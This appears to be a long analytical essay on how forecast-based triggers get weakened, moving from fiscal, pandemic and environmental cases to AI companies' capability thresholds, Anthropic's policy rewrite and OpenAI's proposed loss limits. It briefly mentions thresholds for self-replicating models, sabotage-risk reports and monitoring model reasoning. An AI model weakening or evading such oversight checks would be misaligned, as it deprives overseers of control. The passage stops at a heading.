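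The Fed will soon vote on rates less often as well. It will still meet eight times a year, but at one meeting in 2027 and two in 2028 it will discuss strategy without voting on rates, Liu and Xu (2026) report in *美联储主席宣布将减少议息频次* for China's Xinhua news agency. In *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*, Gerlach (2026) calls the change modest but thinks it could lead to larger rate changes at each meeting and more volatile markets.

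Several former Fed officials object to holding fewer votes while also explaining less. William English, who once ran the Fed's monetary affairs division, told *The New York Times* that "the longer the gap, the more communication does matter," according to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026). Donald Kohn, a former vice chair, said markets can't adjust in advance to worries the Fed never voices.

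Wake Forest University research on Fed announcements found that between 1994 and 2025, Treasury markets reacted more strongly to news when the Fed's guidance was more precise. The researchers think clear guidance can settle a narrow question, but that a precise answer about where rates will be in a few years can backfire because markets react strongly to every word. Most AI timelines also extend at least a few years ahead.

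### Central banks control the rate they forecast

The Fed sets the interest rate that its dots describe, so it can make its forecast come true, and if it doesn't, everyone knows the Fed changed course. A government that says AI will be able to automate AI research by 2028 does not control whether that happens. Several companies in at least two countries are working on it, and they can speed up or slow down regardless of what the government has said. An AI company has partial control, since it sets its own training schedule but does not control its rivals' schedules or what its models turn out to be able to do.

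Statements also have a more direct effect in monetary policy than in AI, where announcing a date for dangerous AI doesn't make it any safer. The economist Alan Blinder, quoted by Morris and colleagues, wrote that central banks generally control only the overnight rate, which matters to almost nobody directly. They affect the economy by changing what people expect about other rates and prices, so a believable statement about the future is itself a policy.

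Unemployment thresholds are a closer match for AI than the Fed's dot plot is, because central banks don't control unemployment either. The Fed and the Bank of England each combined a forecast of unemployment with a promise about interest rates, which they do control. They kept their promises even though their forecasts were wrong, because neither promise depended on when unemployment would reach the threshold. A government could likewise promise to restrict training once AI systems reach a stated capability, while admitting that it doesn't know when that will happen.

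Central banks can also correct their mistakes more easily than governments regulating AI can. The Fed raised rates too late in 2022, which was costly, but it could catch up at its eight scheduled meetings a year. A government that waits too long to restrict a dangerous AI model may find that copies are already out of its control.

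## What happens when a forecast triggers a costly duty

The Fed and the Bank of England had little to gain by biasing their unemployment forecasts, because their thresholds never forced them to raise interest rates. But when a forecast can force a government to cut its budget or buy millions of vaccines, the people who would bear the cost have a reason to interfere. They can bias the forecast, loosen the definition of the event, set the trigger where it will rarely fire, or decline to set one.

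### Biasing the forecast

In December 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which aimed to eliminate the federal deficit by 1991. It set a maximum deficit for each year. If the projected deficit was too high, spending would fall automatically, without another vote.

Congress first gave the final say on the projection to the head of its own audit office, but the Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional in 1986. The job then went to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester*, OMB took a "snapshot" of the coming year's deficit in August, while Congress could still act, and a final one on 15 October. If the final projection was more than $10 billion above the target, automatic cuts had to bring it all the way down to the target, and half of them came from defence.

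This gave officials a strong incentive to understate any projection near the threshold. If the target was $100 billion, a projection of $109 billion led to no cuts, while a projection of $111 billion led to $11 billion of cuts. An official who expected $111 billion could avoid those cuts by lowering the projection by about 1%. Ordinary forecasting errors were many times larger than that, so nobody could have shown that the change was deliberate.

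Cuts under the act also depended only on the projected deficit, so no further cuts followed if the actual deficit turned out larger. For the 1990 fiscal year, the target was $100 billion and the deficit came to about $221 billion. Bias can't explain all of that gap, because rescuing failed savings banks cost far more than expected and a recession began in July 1990.

The budget office did overestimate revenues between 1986 and 1993, according to research by Alan Auerbach summarised in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013). But the last of those years came after Congress had weakened the trigger, and another study the paper cites found bias in the office's revenue forecasts from 1963 to 2003. The act may therefore have reinforced an existing bias.

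Congress could also avoid cuts by changing the targets, and in 1987 it raised them and postponed the balanced budget to 1993. The only significant automatic cut under the original system came in 1986, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester*. Even so, economists at the Minneapolis Fed judged that the targets had constrained spending, although they expected the government to "work harder to escape" them.

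Officials can shade a forecast to avoid cuts only while the gap between the projected deficit and the target is small enough to hide. By the summer of 1990 the gap was so large that the act would have cut many programmes by about a third. Congress changed the rules instead. It capped the spending it approves each year, which it can control, and let the deficit targets move when economic estimates changed, according to a congressional report reproduced by Budget Counsel (2018).

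Europe offers a better test, because only some governments there faced a deficit limit. Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. Frankel and Schreger compared official budget forecasts with results in 17 European countries, mostly between 1999 and 2011. They then checked whether governments whose latest deficit was already above 3% made more optimistic forecasts if they used the euro than if they didn't.

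| Forecast horizon | Forecasts | Average over-optimism, all 17 countries | Extra over-optimism of euro governments above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 243 | 0.52% of GDP | 1.77% of GDP |
| Two years | 210 | 1.29% of GDP | 2.16% of GDP |

With errors this large, a government with a true deficit of 4.5% next year could forecast 2.7% and appear to be within the limit. Using the euro made no significant difference by itself, so the bias appeared mainly when governments had trouble staying within the limit. Before the financial crisis, euro governments forecast a deficit above 3% two years ahead only once, yet they ran such deficits more often than governments outside the euro did. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2016) found that private forecasters, who were not bound by the limit, did not avoid forecasting deficits above 3% in this way, which makes honest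 optimism a less likely explanation for the governments' forecasts.

The two-year result is statistically weaker than the one-year result. The researchers also can't cleanly separate the effect of crossing 3% from that of having a large deficit, since the two go together. The crisis hit several of the worst offenders unusually hard, which made their forecasts look worse.

The duty doesn't have to be heavy to produce this effect. A euro government with an excessive deficit can be fined, but none has ever paid a fine. In practice it faces an embarrassing reprimand, which an optimistic forecast postpones.

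Canada's government underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, after it had committed itself more firmly to a balanced budget. Frankel and Schreger mention one possible reason, that pessimistic forecasts made the government less likely to miss its target. The American act penalised the government for forecasting a large deficit, whereas Canadian ministers would have suffered for actually running one. So a government that made AI companies stop training whenever they predicted a dangerous capability should expect reassuring predictions, while one that penalised them for dangers they had failed to predict should expect alarming ones.

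### Loosening the definition

The World Health Organization (WHO) could not have skewed its assessment of swine flu in 2009 so easily, because laboratories around the world were publishing case counts. People argued instead about what the counts meant.

WHO ranked the threat of a flu pandemic on a six-phase scale. In April 2009 it revised the phase descriptions to make them "more precise, and based upon observable phenomena", according to the guidance reposted in *The WHO Pandemic Phases*. Phase 6, a full pandemic, required the virus to be spreading through communities in at least two countries in one WHO region and at least one country in another, but it did not require the disease to be severe.

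Several governments, including those of Britain and Germany, had attached expensive duties to this scale by signing advance contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when WHO declared phase 6. Critics called these "sleeping contracts". Governments had been preparing for bird flu, which kills a large share of the people known to have caught it. When WHO revised the scale, it kept six phases to avoid disrupting national plans, most of which already used them.

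WHO moved to phase 5 on 29 April. By mid-May swine flu was close to meeting the definition of phase 6, and countries including Britain, Japan and China urged WHO to consider severity before declaring it. They were trying to loosen their own obligations by making the definition stricter. A senior WHO official said the organisation would look for signs of greater harm, but it declared phase 6 on 11 June. WHO then considered the disease about as severe as seasonal flu, except that young, healthy people seemed to suffer more, according to *The swine flu vaccine, public attitudes, and researcher interpretations*, a review of research on the vaccine.

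Critics then made the opposite accusation, that WHO had removed severity from its definition of a pandemic in April so that it could declare one. IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reports that WHO denied this. The critics had some evidence. In May 2009, WHO deleted a statement on its website that a pandemic causes "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO replied that this had been a description, not a definition. An independent review later found no evidence of wrongdoing, but criticised WHO for doing too little to clear up the confusion.

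People cared so much about the wording because of the money involved. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated less than a tenth of its population. By February 2010 laboratories had confirmed only about 16,000 deaths worldwide, which made the pandemic look trivial. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* points out that such counts can't be compared with the millions of deaths attributed to earlier pandemics, because researchers estimated those from the total rise in mortality. A later estimate of that kind put swine flu deaths at roughly 150,000 to 575,000 in the first year.

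Adding severity to the definition would have had a drawback too, because severity became clear too late to guide the decision. When many governments were deciding whether to buy vaccine in June 2009, the worst plausible fatality rate was still close to that of the 1957 and 1968 pandemics, according to *Determinants of the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic in Europe*. Better estimates arrived only in late August. Severity mattered more to the decision than spread did, but only spread was easy to measure early. Public health officials tend to resolve this conflict by erring on the side of safety, as the independent review noted in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011).

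The review recommended that WHO revise its guidance and develop ways to measure severity, according to a summary by the ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency. In 2013 WHO reduced the scale to four phases and stopped tying it to what countries should do. Each government would assess its own risk and choose its own response.

This ended the argument over the definition because less depended on it. When WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, no government was required to act. WHO had already declared a public health emergency of international concern on 30 January, and many governments had done little in the six weeks since. A binding trigger might have made them act sooner, or they might have spent February arguing about whether its conditions had been met.

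### Setting the trigger where it rarely fires

The World Bank tried to avoid both problems in 2017, when it sold $320 million of "pandemic bonds" and arranged another $105 million of cover through insurance-like contracts. Investors in the bonds earned 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points more than a standard market interest rate. In return, they would lose some or all of their money if there was a serious outbreak, and the Bank would use it to help poor countries respond.

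The bonds' trigger relied on official counts instead of anyone's forecast or judgement. For Ebola, the bonds would begin to pay after 250 confirmed deaths, if at least 20 of them were in a second country. Nobody could bias these numbers much or argue about what they meant. But many disasters could fail to meet the terms.

Between August 2018 and June 2020, an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed about 2,300 people, roughly nine times the required total. Only a few people died across the border in Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing. The Bank did send about $60 million from a separate cash fund, which had no such trigger.

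The second-country rule was a poor measure of need, since an outbreak within one poor country can overwhelm it. The rule can also penalise success, because a country gets no payment if its health workers stop the virus at the border. But such a rule helps to sell bonds. An investor who expects to lose the whole stake once in 20 years needs about 5 percentage points of extra interest a year to break even. If a lower threshold made the loss twice as likely, the investor would need about 10. Donor governments, including Japan and Germany, paid for much of the cover, so they also had an interest in keeping its price down.

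A strict trigger can be set in good faith. Insurance against rare disasters is often good value, and an insurer that paid out for every outbreak would have to charge very high premiums. But the investors and donors who agreed the terms would pay more if the trigger were easier to meet, and the people most likely to catch Ebola had much less influence over where it was set.

COVID-19 did trigger a payment, but slowly. The terms required an outbreak to last 12 weeks and to be growing in the eligible countries. According to a calculation published in early April 2020, the virus had not met the growth condition. About a week later, a new calculation showed that it had. By then the virus had killed more than 100,000 people worldwide. The bonds and contracts paid about $196 million, which the Bank divided among 64 countries, or about $3 million each. The Bank later dropped plans for a second issue.

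A trigger based on counted events is hard to manipulate, but by the time an AI system has caused a measurable number of deaths, a rule that restricts its release may be useless. A forecast could trigger the rule earlier, but people could bias the forecast.

### Declining to set a trigger

Agencies can avoid all these difficulties by promising to watch a problem without saying what they will do about it. US federal land agencies have often done this under the name of adaptive management, which is meant to involve acting despite uncertainty, monitoring the results and adjusting. Schultz and Nie (2012), in *Decision-making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, examined whether firm triggers could stop agencies from abusing this flexibility.

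One example is the Northwest Forest Plan of 1994, which governs logging on federal land in the Pacific Northwest. It exists largely because of the northern spotted owl, a threatened bird that lives in old forests. The plan requires officials to monitor the owl, but it does not require logging to change if the population falls to a given level. The scientists who designed the monitoring programme agreed in 1999 that it needed such triggers, but left them out because the issue was too complex to settle at the time.

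The same plan shows why an agency might be reluctant to add one. It required officials to look for certain rare species before logging and to protect any they found. According to a scientist who had led the team behind the plan, the agency dropped the timber sale in most cases where officials found one of these species. Partly for this reason, the forests produced much less timber than officials had predicted. From 2000, the Clinton and Bush administrations repeatedly tried to change the requirements, which led to years of lawsuits.

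Schultz and Nie describe the pursuit of discretion as one of the most universal biases of government agencies. Agencies may prefer triggers that let them do more. *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz 2011) lists one from the Tongass National Forest in Alaska. If loggers there harvested 100 million board feet in two consecutive years, the agency would plan timber sales across more of the forest, including some roadless areas.

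When agencies do agree to a restrictive trigger, they can keep much of their discretion by how they set the details. In the Pinedale gas field in Wyoming, a 15% fall in the number of mule deer obliges the Bureau of Land Management to choose a response from a list. The bureau measured the fall from 2006, six years after drilling had intensified. Suppose a herd of 100 deer had already shrunk to 70 by then. The bureau wouldn't have to respond until the herd fell below 60, when 40% of the original deer would be gone. Conservation groups also complained that the listed responses were closer to recommendations, and that gas companies would have to approve any change to their operations.

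A federal judge in California rejected one plan because crossing its triggers led mainly to meetings, with no required goals or deadlines. Another judge rejected a plan for salmon in the Columbia River, writing that it is not enough "to simply promise to figure it all out in the future".

Courts can't always force an agency to keep a vague promise. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that a land plan's statement that off-road vehicle use "will be monitored" was not a binding commitment that a court could enforce. Judges are more willing to step in when an agency has to monitor something before it can take an action it wants, such as selling timber. A court upheld a plan for salmon and other fish in California's Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers because its triggers were enforceable and officials had to show compliance before deciding on each year's water deliveries.

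An agency can have good reasons to decline a trigger. Monitoring under the Northwest Forest Plan cost more than $50 million in ten years, and an agency can't be sure that Congress will pay for it. *Trigger Itch* (Nie 2010), a blog post, proposed triggers for national forests. One reader objected to fixing the response in advance because scientists would know more by the time it was needed. The reader preferred a rule that would bring everyone back together if a species missed its target. That rule is sensible if the group can then agree, but it leaves the hardest decision for later. Nie expected politicians and interest groups to negotiate most trigger points.

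Schultz and Nie studied controversial, high-profile plans, most of which had triggers of some kind, so their study is more informative about how agencies weaken triggers than about how often they refuse to set them. They also inferred agencies' motives from what the agencies did, since few officials would admit to avoiding a trigger to keep their freedom.

### What people can reach

People seem to choose among these responses mostly according to what they control. The White House budget office and the euro governments made the forecasts themselves, and could blame any error on the economy. The governments that owed money for vaccines controlled neither the case counts nor the declaration, so they lobbied over the definition. Pandemic bond investors had no influence over an outbreak once it began, but they could refuse to buy bonds whose terms they disliked. Land agencies could decline to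 set a trigger until a court or a law required one.

Blocking one response may therefore encourage another. If a law made independent experts forecast AI capabilities, companies would lose the chance to bias the forecast and would have more reason to fight over the definition or the threshold. They would probably fight hardest before the law passed, when few outsiders were following the details.

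### A red line with no fixed consequence

A leader can also announce a trigger in public without specifying the duty it creates. On 20 August 2012, when a reporter asked about Syria's chemical weapons, President Obama said the United States would see a red line if "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" started moving around or being used. "That would change my calculus," he said. He warned of enormous consequences but did not say what they would be.

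He may have hoped to deter the Syrian government without committing himself to a war. Vagueness can help with this understandable aim, because an opponent who doesn't know the punishment may fear the worst. But it left his administration to decide, under public scrutiny, what counted as crossing the line and how to respond.

The evidence came gradually. In April 2013 the White House told senators that intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. It added that "intelligence assessments alone are not sufficient" and asked for corroborated facts. This standard was reasonable given the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons ten years earlier, but it also postponed the decision. In June the White House said it now had high confidence that Syria had used chemical weapons several times and killed 100 to 150 people.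 It responded by increasing its support for the rebels, which was less than most people would have expected from the phrase "enormous consequences".

On 21 August, a year and a day after Obama's remark, rockets filled with sarin hit the suburbs of Damascus. The US government put the death toll at 1,429. Obama decided that he should order a military strike, but on 31 August he said he would first ask Congress to authorise it. Britain's Parliament had voted against taking part two days earlier, and Congress looked likely to refuse too. On 4 September, Obama told reporters in Stockholm that the world had set the red line, not him.

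Congress never held a decisive vote, because Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. By June 2014 inspectors had overseen the removal of the last of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals Syria had declared. Obama's defenders argue that air strikes could not have achieved this, and that Syria agreed only because it feared an attack. His critics argue that he damaged the credibility of American threats. Syria had kept some of its weapons and used sarin again in April 2017.

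By the end of August 2013, the administration was highly confident about what had happened and who was responsible, but it still had to work out what the president had promised. Better intelligence would not have settled what to do.

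## Capability thresholds in AI company safety policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, described how capable an AI model would have to become before it needed stronger safeguards, and what the company would do if those safeguards weren't ready. When Obama announced his red line for Syria, by contrast, he didn't say what would follow if Syria crossed it.

This is an if-then commitment, and it has four parts. For biological weapons they look roughly like this:

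1. **Threshold.** The model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a weapon.
2. **Test.** The company checks whether the model has reached that level.
3. **Safeguard.** If it has, the company adds filters that block dangerous answers, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) against theft.
4. **Pause.** If the company can't yet do this, it stops training or delays release until it can.

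Two companies can commit to adding safeguards at the same capability threshold even if one expects dangerous capabilities in two years and the other in 20, because neither has to add them until a model reaches the threshold. But tests have to show clearly when that happens.

### What Anthropic promised, and what it changed

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models they would cover. In the post announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had wanted the first version to force its own staff to take safeguards seriously and to encourage rivals to copy it. It had also wanted to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act too.

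The promise to pause always had exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. A footnote in the October 2024 version went further, saying Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, it would also admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

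The company also rewrote many of the details. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records these changes, among others:

| Date | Earlier rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive unaided needs stronger safeguards | Such a model needs more testing, and Anthropic speeds up its preparations |
| October 2024 | Anthropic runs tests specified in advance | Anthropic argues that the model is far enough from the threshold |
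| October 2024 | Full testing every three months | Full testing every six months |
| March 2025 | Anthropic defines tests for the next safety level by the time it builds models at the current one | Anthropic reconsiders its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state |

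Most of these changes gave Anthropic more freedom, but it also added thresholds. In 2024 it introduced one for AI that significantly speeds up AI research, and in 2025 it split that threshold into two levels. It also added one for AI that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons.

Some changes seem to have come from experience. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted on its policy updates page that it had not fully complied with the first version of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The first version had also required a safety margin large enough that a model would stay below the threshold after a sixfold increase in effective computing power, but Anthropic found that it couldn't predict abilities well enough to establish one with confidence.

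The May 2025 change is harder to accept as routine, because it came eight days before Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. Anthropic argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through an employee stealing the weights. That may be correct, but by then the company must have had a good idea of which requirements it could meet.

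### Acting because a threshold can't be ruled out

In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that its Claude Opus 4 model needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it applied them because it could no longer show that they were unnecessary. This precautionary activation reverses the burden of proof, because the company adds safeguards unless it can make a good case that the model is below the threshold.

Biology shows why a company might need such a rule. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, but passing them doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help. The company therefore can't argue strongly that the risk is low or that it is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. OpenAI took the same precaution in July 2025, when it treated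 its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it was.

Precaution is easy to justify when the safeguard costs little. Suppose a filter costs 2 units and would prevent a harm of 100 units if the model has crossed the threshold. By the cost-loss rule, the filter is worthwhile if the chance that the model has crossed is above 2%. A pause that costs 40 units and prevents the same harm is worthwhile only if that chance is above 40%. A company that puts the chance at 20% should therefore install the filter and keep training. Anthropic says it could apply ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, but it did not expect the same of higher levels.

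Precautionary activation is also a weak warning. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would convince governments of the danger, but "we can't rule it out" convinced few of them. An official could take the same announcement as evidence of danger or of a careful company.

By early 2026 Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for automating AI research. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two levels. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later it replaced its whole safety policy.

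### What version 3.0 dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of the policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists differ greatly for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a model make a strong argument that even people backed by the most powerful states couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security projects, log all its critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish reports on the risks. It describes its more detailed safety goals as public targets that it will grade itself against, "not hard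 commitments".

Anthropic did keep some promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models clearly have strong safeguards | Delay as needed until its own are at least as good |
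| A rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen but is likely enough to prepare for, and a pause would hurt the company most then. In April, version 3.1 of the policy clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks it should, which it could always do even without a policy.

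Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. It had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. On the third point, it cited a RAND report which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by writing easy requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

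### A broken promise or a useless one

Critics think Anthropic gave up its most important promise just as it began to matter. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that the change was understandable, but he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

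Anthropic argues in its defence that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful companies stop, it says, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on leading models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone.

A hypothetical example shows when this defence works. Three companies would each lose 2 units by pausing. If only one pauses, it prevents 1 unit of expected harm because the others carry on, but if all three pause, they prevent 10. Each company is right to refuse to pause alone, since it would lose 2 units to prevent 1. However, all three should sign an agreement to pause, since together they would lose 6 units to prevent 10. On these figures, a promise to pause only if the others do is more sensible than an unconditional one.

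The defence depends heavily on the assumption that a lone pause prevents little. If rivals copy the leading company's methods, its pause slows them down too. A pause might also persuade a government that the danger is real, which Anthropic once hoped its thresholds would do. Every company in the example can truthfully say that it would pause if the others did, so none will pause unless somebody organises an agreement.

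Anthropic changed its rule openly, before reaching the higher levels, and did not secretly train a model that the rule prohibited, so "broken" is not quite the right word either. However, people had reason to value the old promise mainly because it would bind Anthropic when keeping it became difficult. If Anthropic could withdraw the promise at that point, it was closer to a statement of intent.

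### Did Anthropic choose the vagueness or discover it?

The timing of Anthropic's complaint is weak evidence of its motive. An honest company would find its thresholds ambiguous as its models approached them, just as a company that wanted to escape them would, because it is easy to tell that a very weak model is below a threshold.

Evidence from people who don't sell models is more useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's update of 20 November, found that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, and its best-known measure is the length of task that a model completes about half the time. Cotra, who had joined METR, had already described the problem in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The estimate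 for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all the tasks in the test, and METR had too few long tasks to tell how much more it could do. If a policy had set a threshold at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had crossed it.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update. The new results show that models are much better at work that a computer can check than at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of them useful. It adds that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research also needs judgement,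 so whether a model "can do AI research" depends partly on how much weight the tester gives to judgement.

A more exact threshold doesn't remove the problem. Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. The difference is large, because progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't double when researchers work twice as fast. Anthropic chose the rate of progress, and doubling that probably takes a more capable model. Even then, METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration in October extended well above and below a factor of two. METR reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to interpret the evidence, although they could see what Anthropic later redacted.

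So Anthropic probably did discover the ambiguity, but it chose how to respond. In 2025, when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it acted as though the model had. It could have applied the same rule to pausing, and the measurement problem was no reason not to. Its other two reasons, politics and competition, explain much better why it didn't, and both concern the downsides of a pause. Anthropic stated them openly, which counts against the suspicion that it used the ambiguity to hide its motives.

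### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. Both have also allowed for the possibility that their rivals will be less careful.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. If a model could open up new routes to severe harm, its capability is "Critical", and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

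OpenAI said in November 2026 that it now requires safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough, and a review each time a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. It has also announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached "Critical", its highest threshold, for hacking, and it released both models with safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute said its own tests supported the rating.

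Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. In September 2025 the company added a level for AI that can manipulate people on a large scale, and extended its safety reviews to some models that only its own staff use. The February 2025 version presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that whether Google adopted them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

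| Company | What it may do if rivals are less careful | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Continue without meeting its recommendations for the industry | Explain how the comparison with rivals affected its decision, and get board approval if this played a major role |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Relax its safeguards | Confirm the change in risk, announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival |
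| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not adopt the safeguards it recommends | None as specific as the other two |

OpenAI's clause is the most precise of the three because it refers to another company's release, which outsiders can see. It also limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, although OpenAI judges whether it has met the conditions. If all three companies used their clauses, each could cite the other two as the reason. Applying a version of OpenAI's rule to every company would at least slow this down, because none could lower its safeguards to the level of the least careful one.

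### From lone pauses to a common pace

Amodei's company, Anthropic, decided in February 2026 not to promise to slow down alone. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough and that the whole industry had to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He expected progress to "still seem fast" even at that slower pace. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

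Like Altman, Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, responded favourably to the first essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but asked why the competing companies should set its pace. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning and was about to sell shares. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in a slowdown that keeps everyone in their current positions, which is a reason to have someone else write the rules even if the slowdown is a good idea.

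Companies that want to slow down together also have to agree on what to measure. Altman has presented three proposals the industry has discussed to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. The article predicted that OpenAI would soon learn how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a number in November.

### A limit on loss

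A language model first learns by predicting text, in a stage called pretraining. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Researchers average this over a large body of text that the model hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

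A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. One that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Some researchers prefer to quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so loss is sometimes called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures on 22 November and argued that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for common measures was more urgent. Under his proposal, developers would promise not to go below a given loss until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be a successor to today's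 practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

This is another if-then commitment, but its weakness is the opposite of Anthropic's. Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had reached the danger it named, such as helping a novice make a weapon. Pachocki's proposal relies on loss, which companies can measure to three decimal places, but he couldn't say what danger to expect. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He admits that he doesn't know what they will be and that possibly nobody is testing for them yet (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

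A company can set a loss limit without a date, but OpenAI's figures suggest how quickly such a limit could become urgent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to the losses of 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.1 would have taken about four and a half years at the old rate, but takes less than eight months at the new one. A company that had agreed in 2025 to a limit 0.1 below its latest model's loss might have expected to reach it around 2030. The figures call for some caution because OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration comes from how OpenAI measured loss.

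### What loss leaves out

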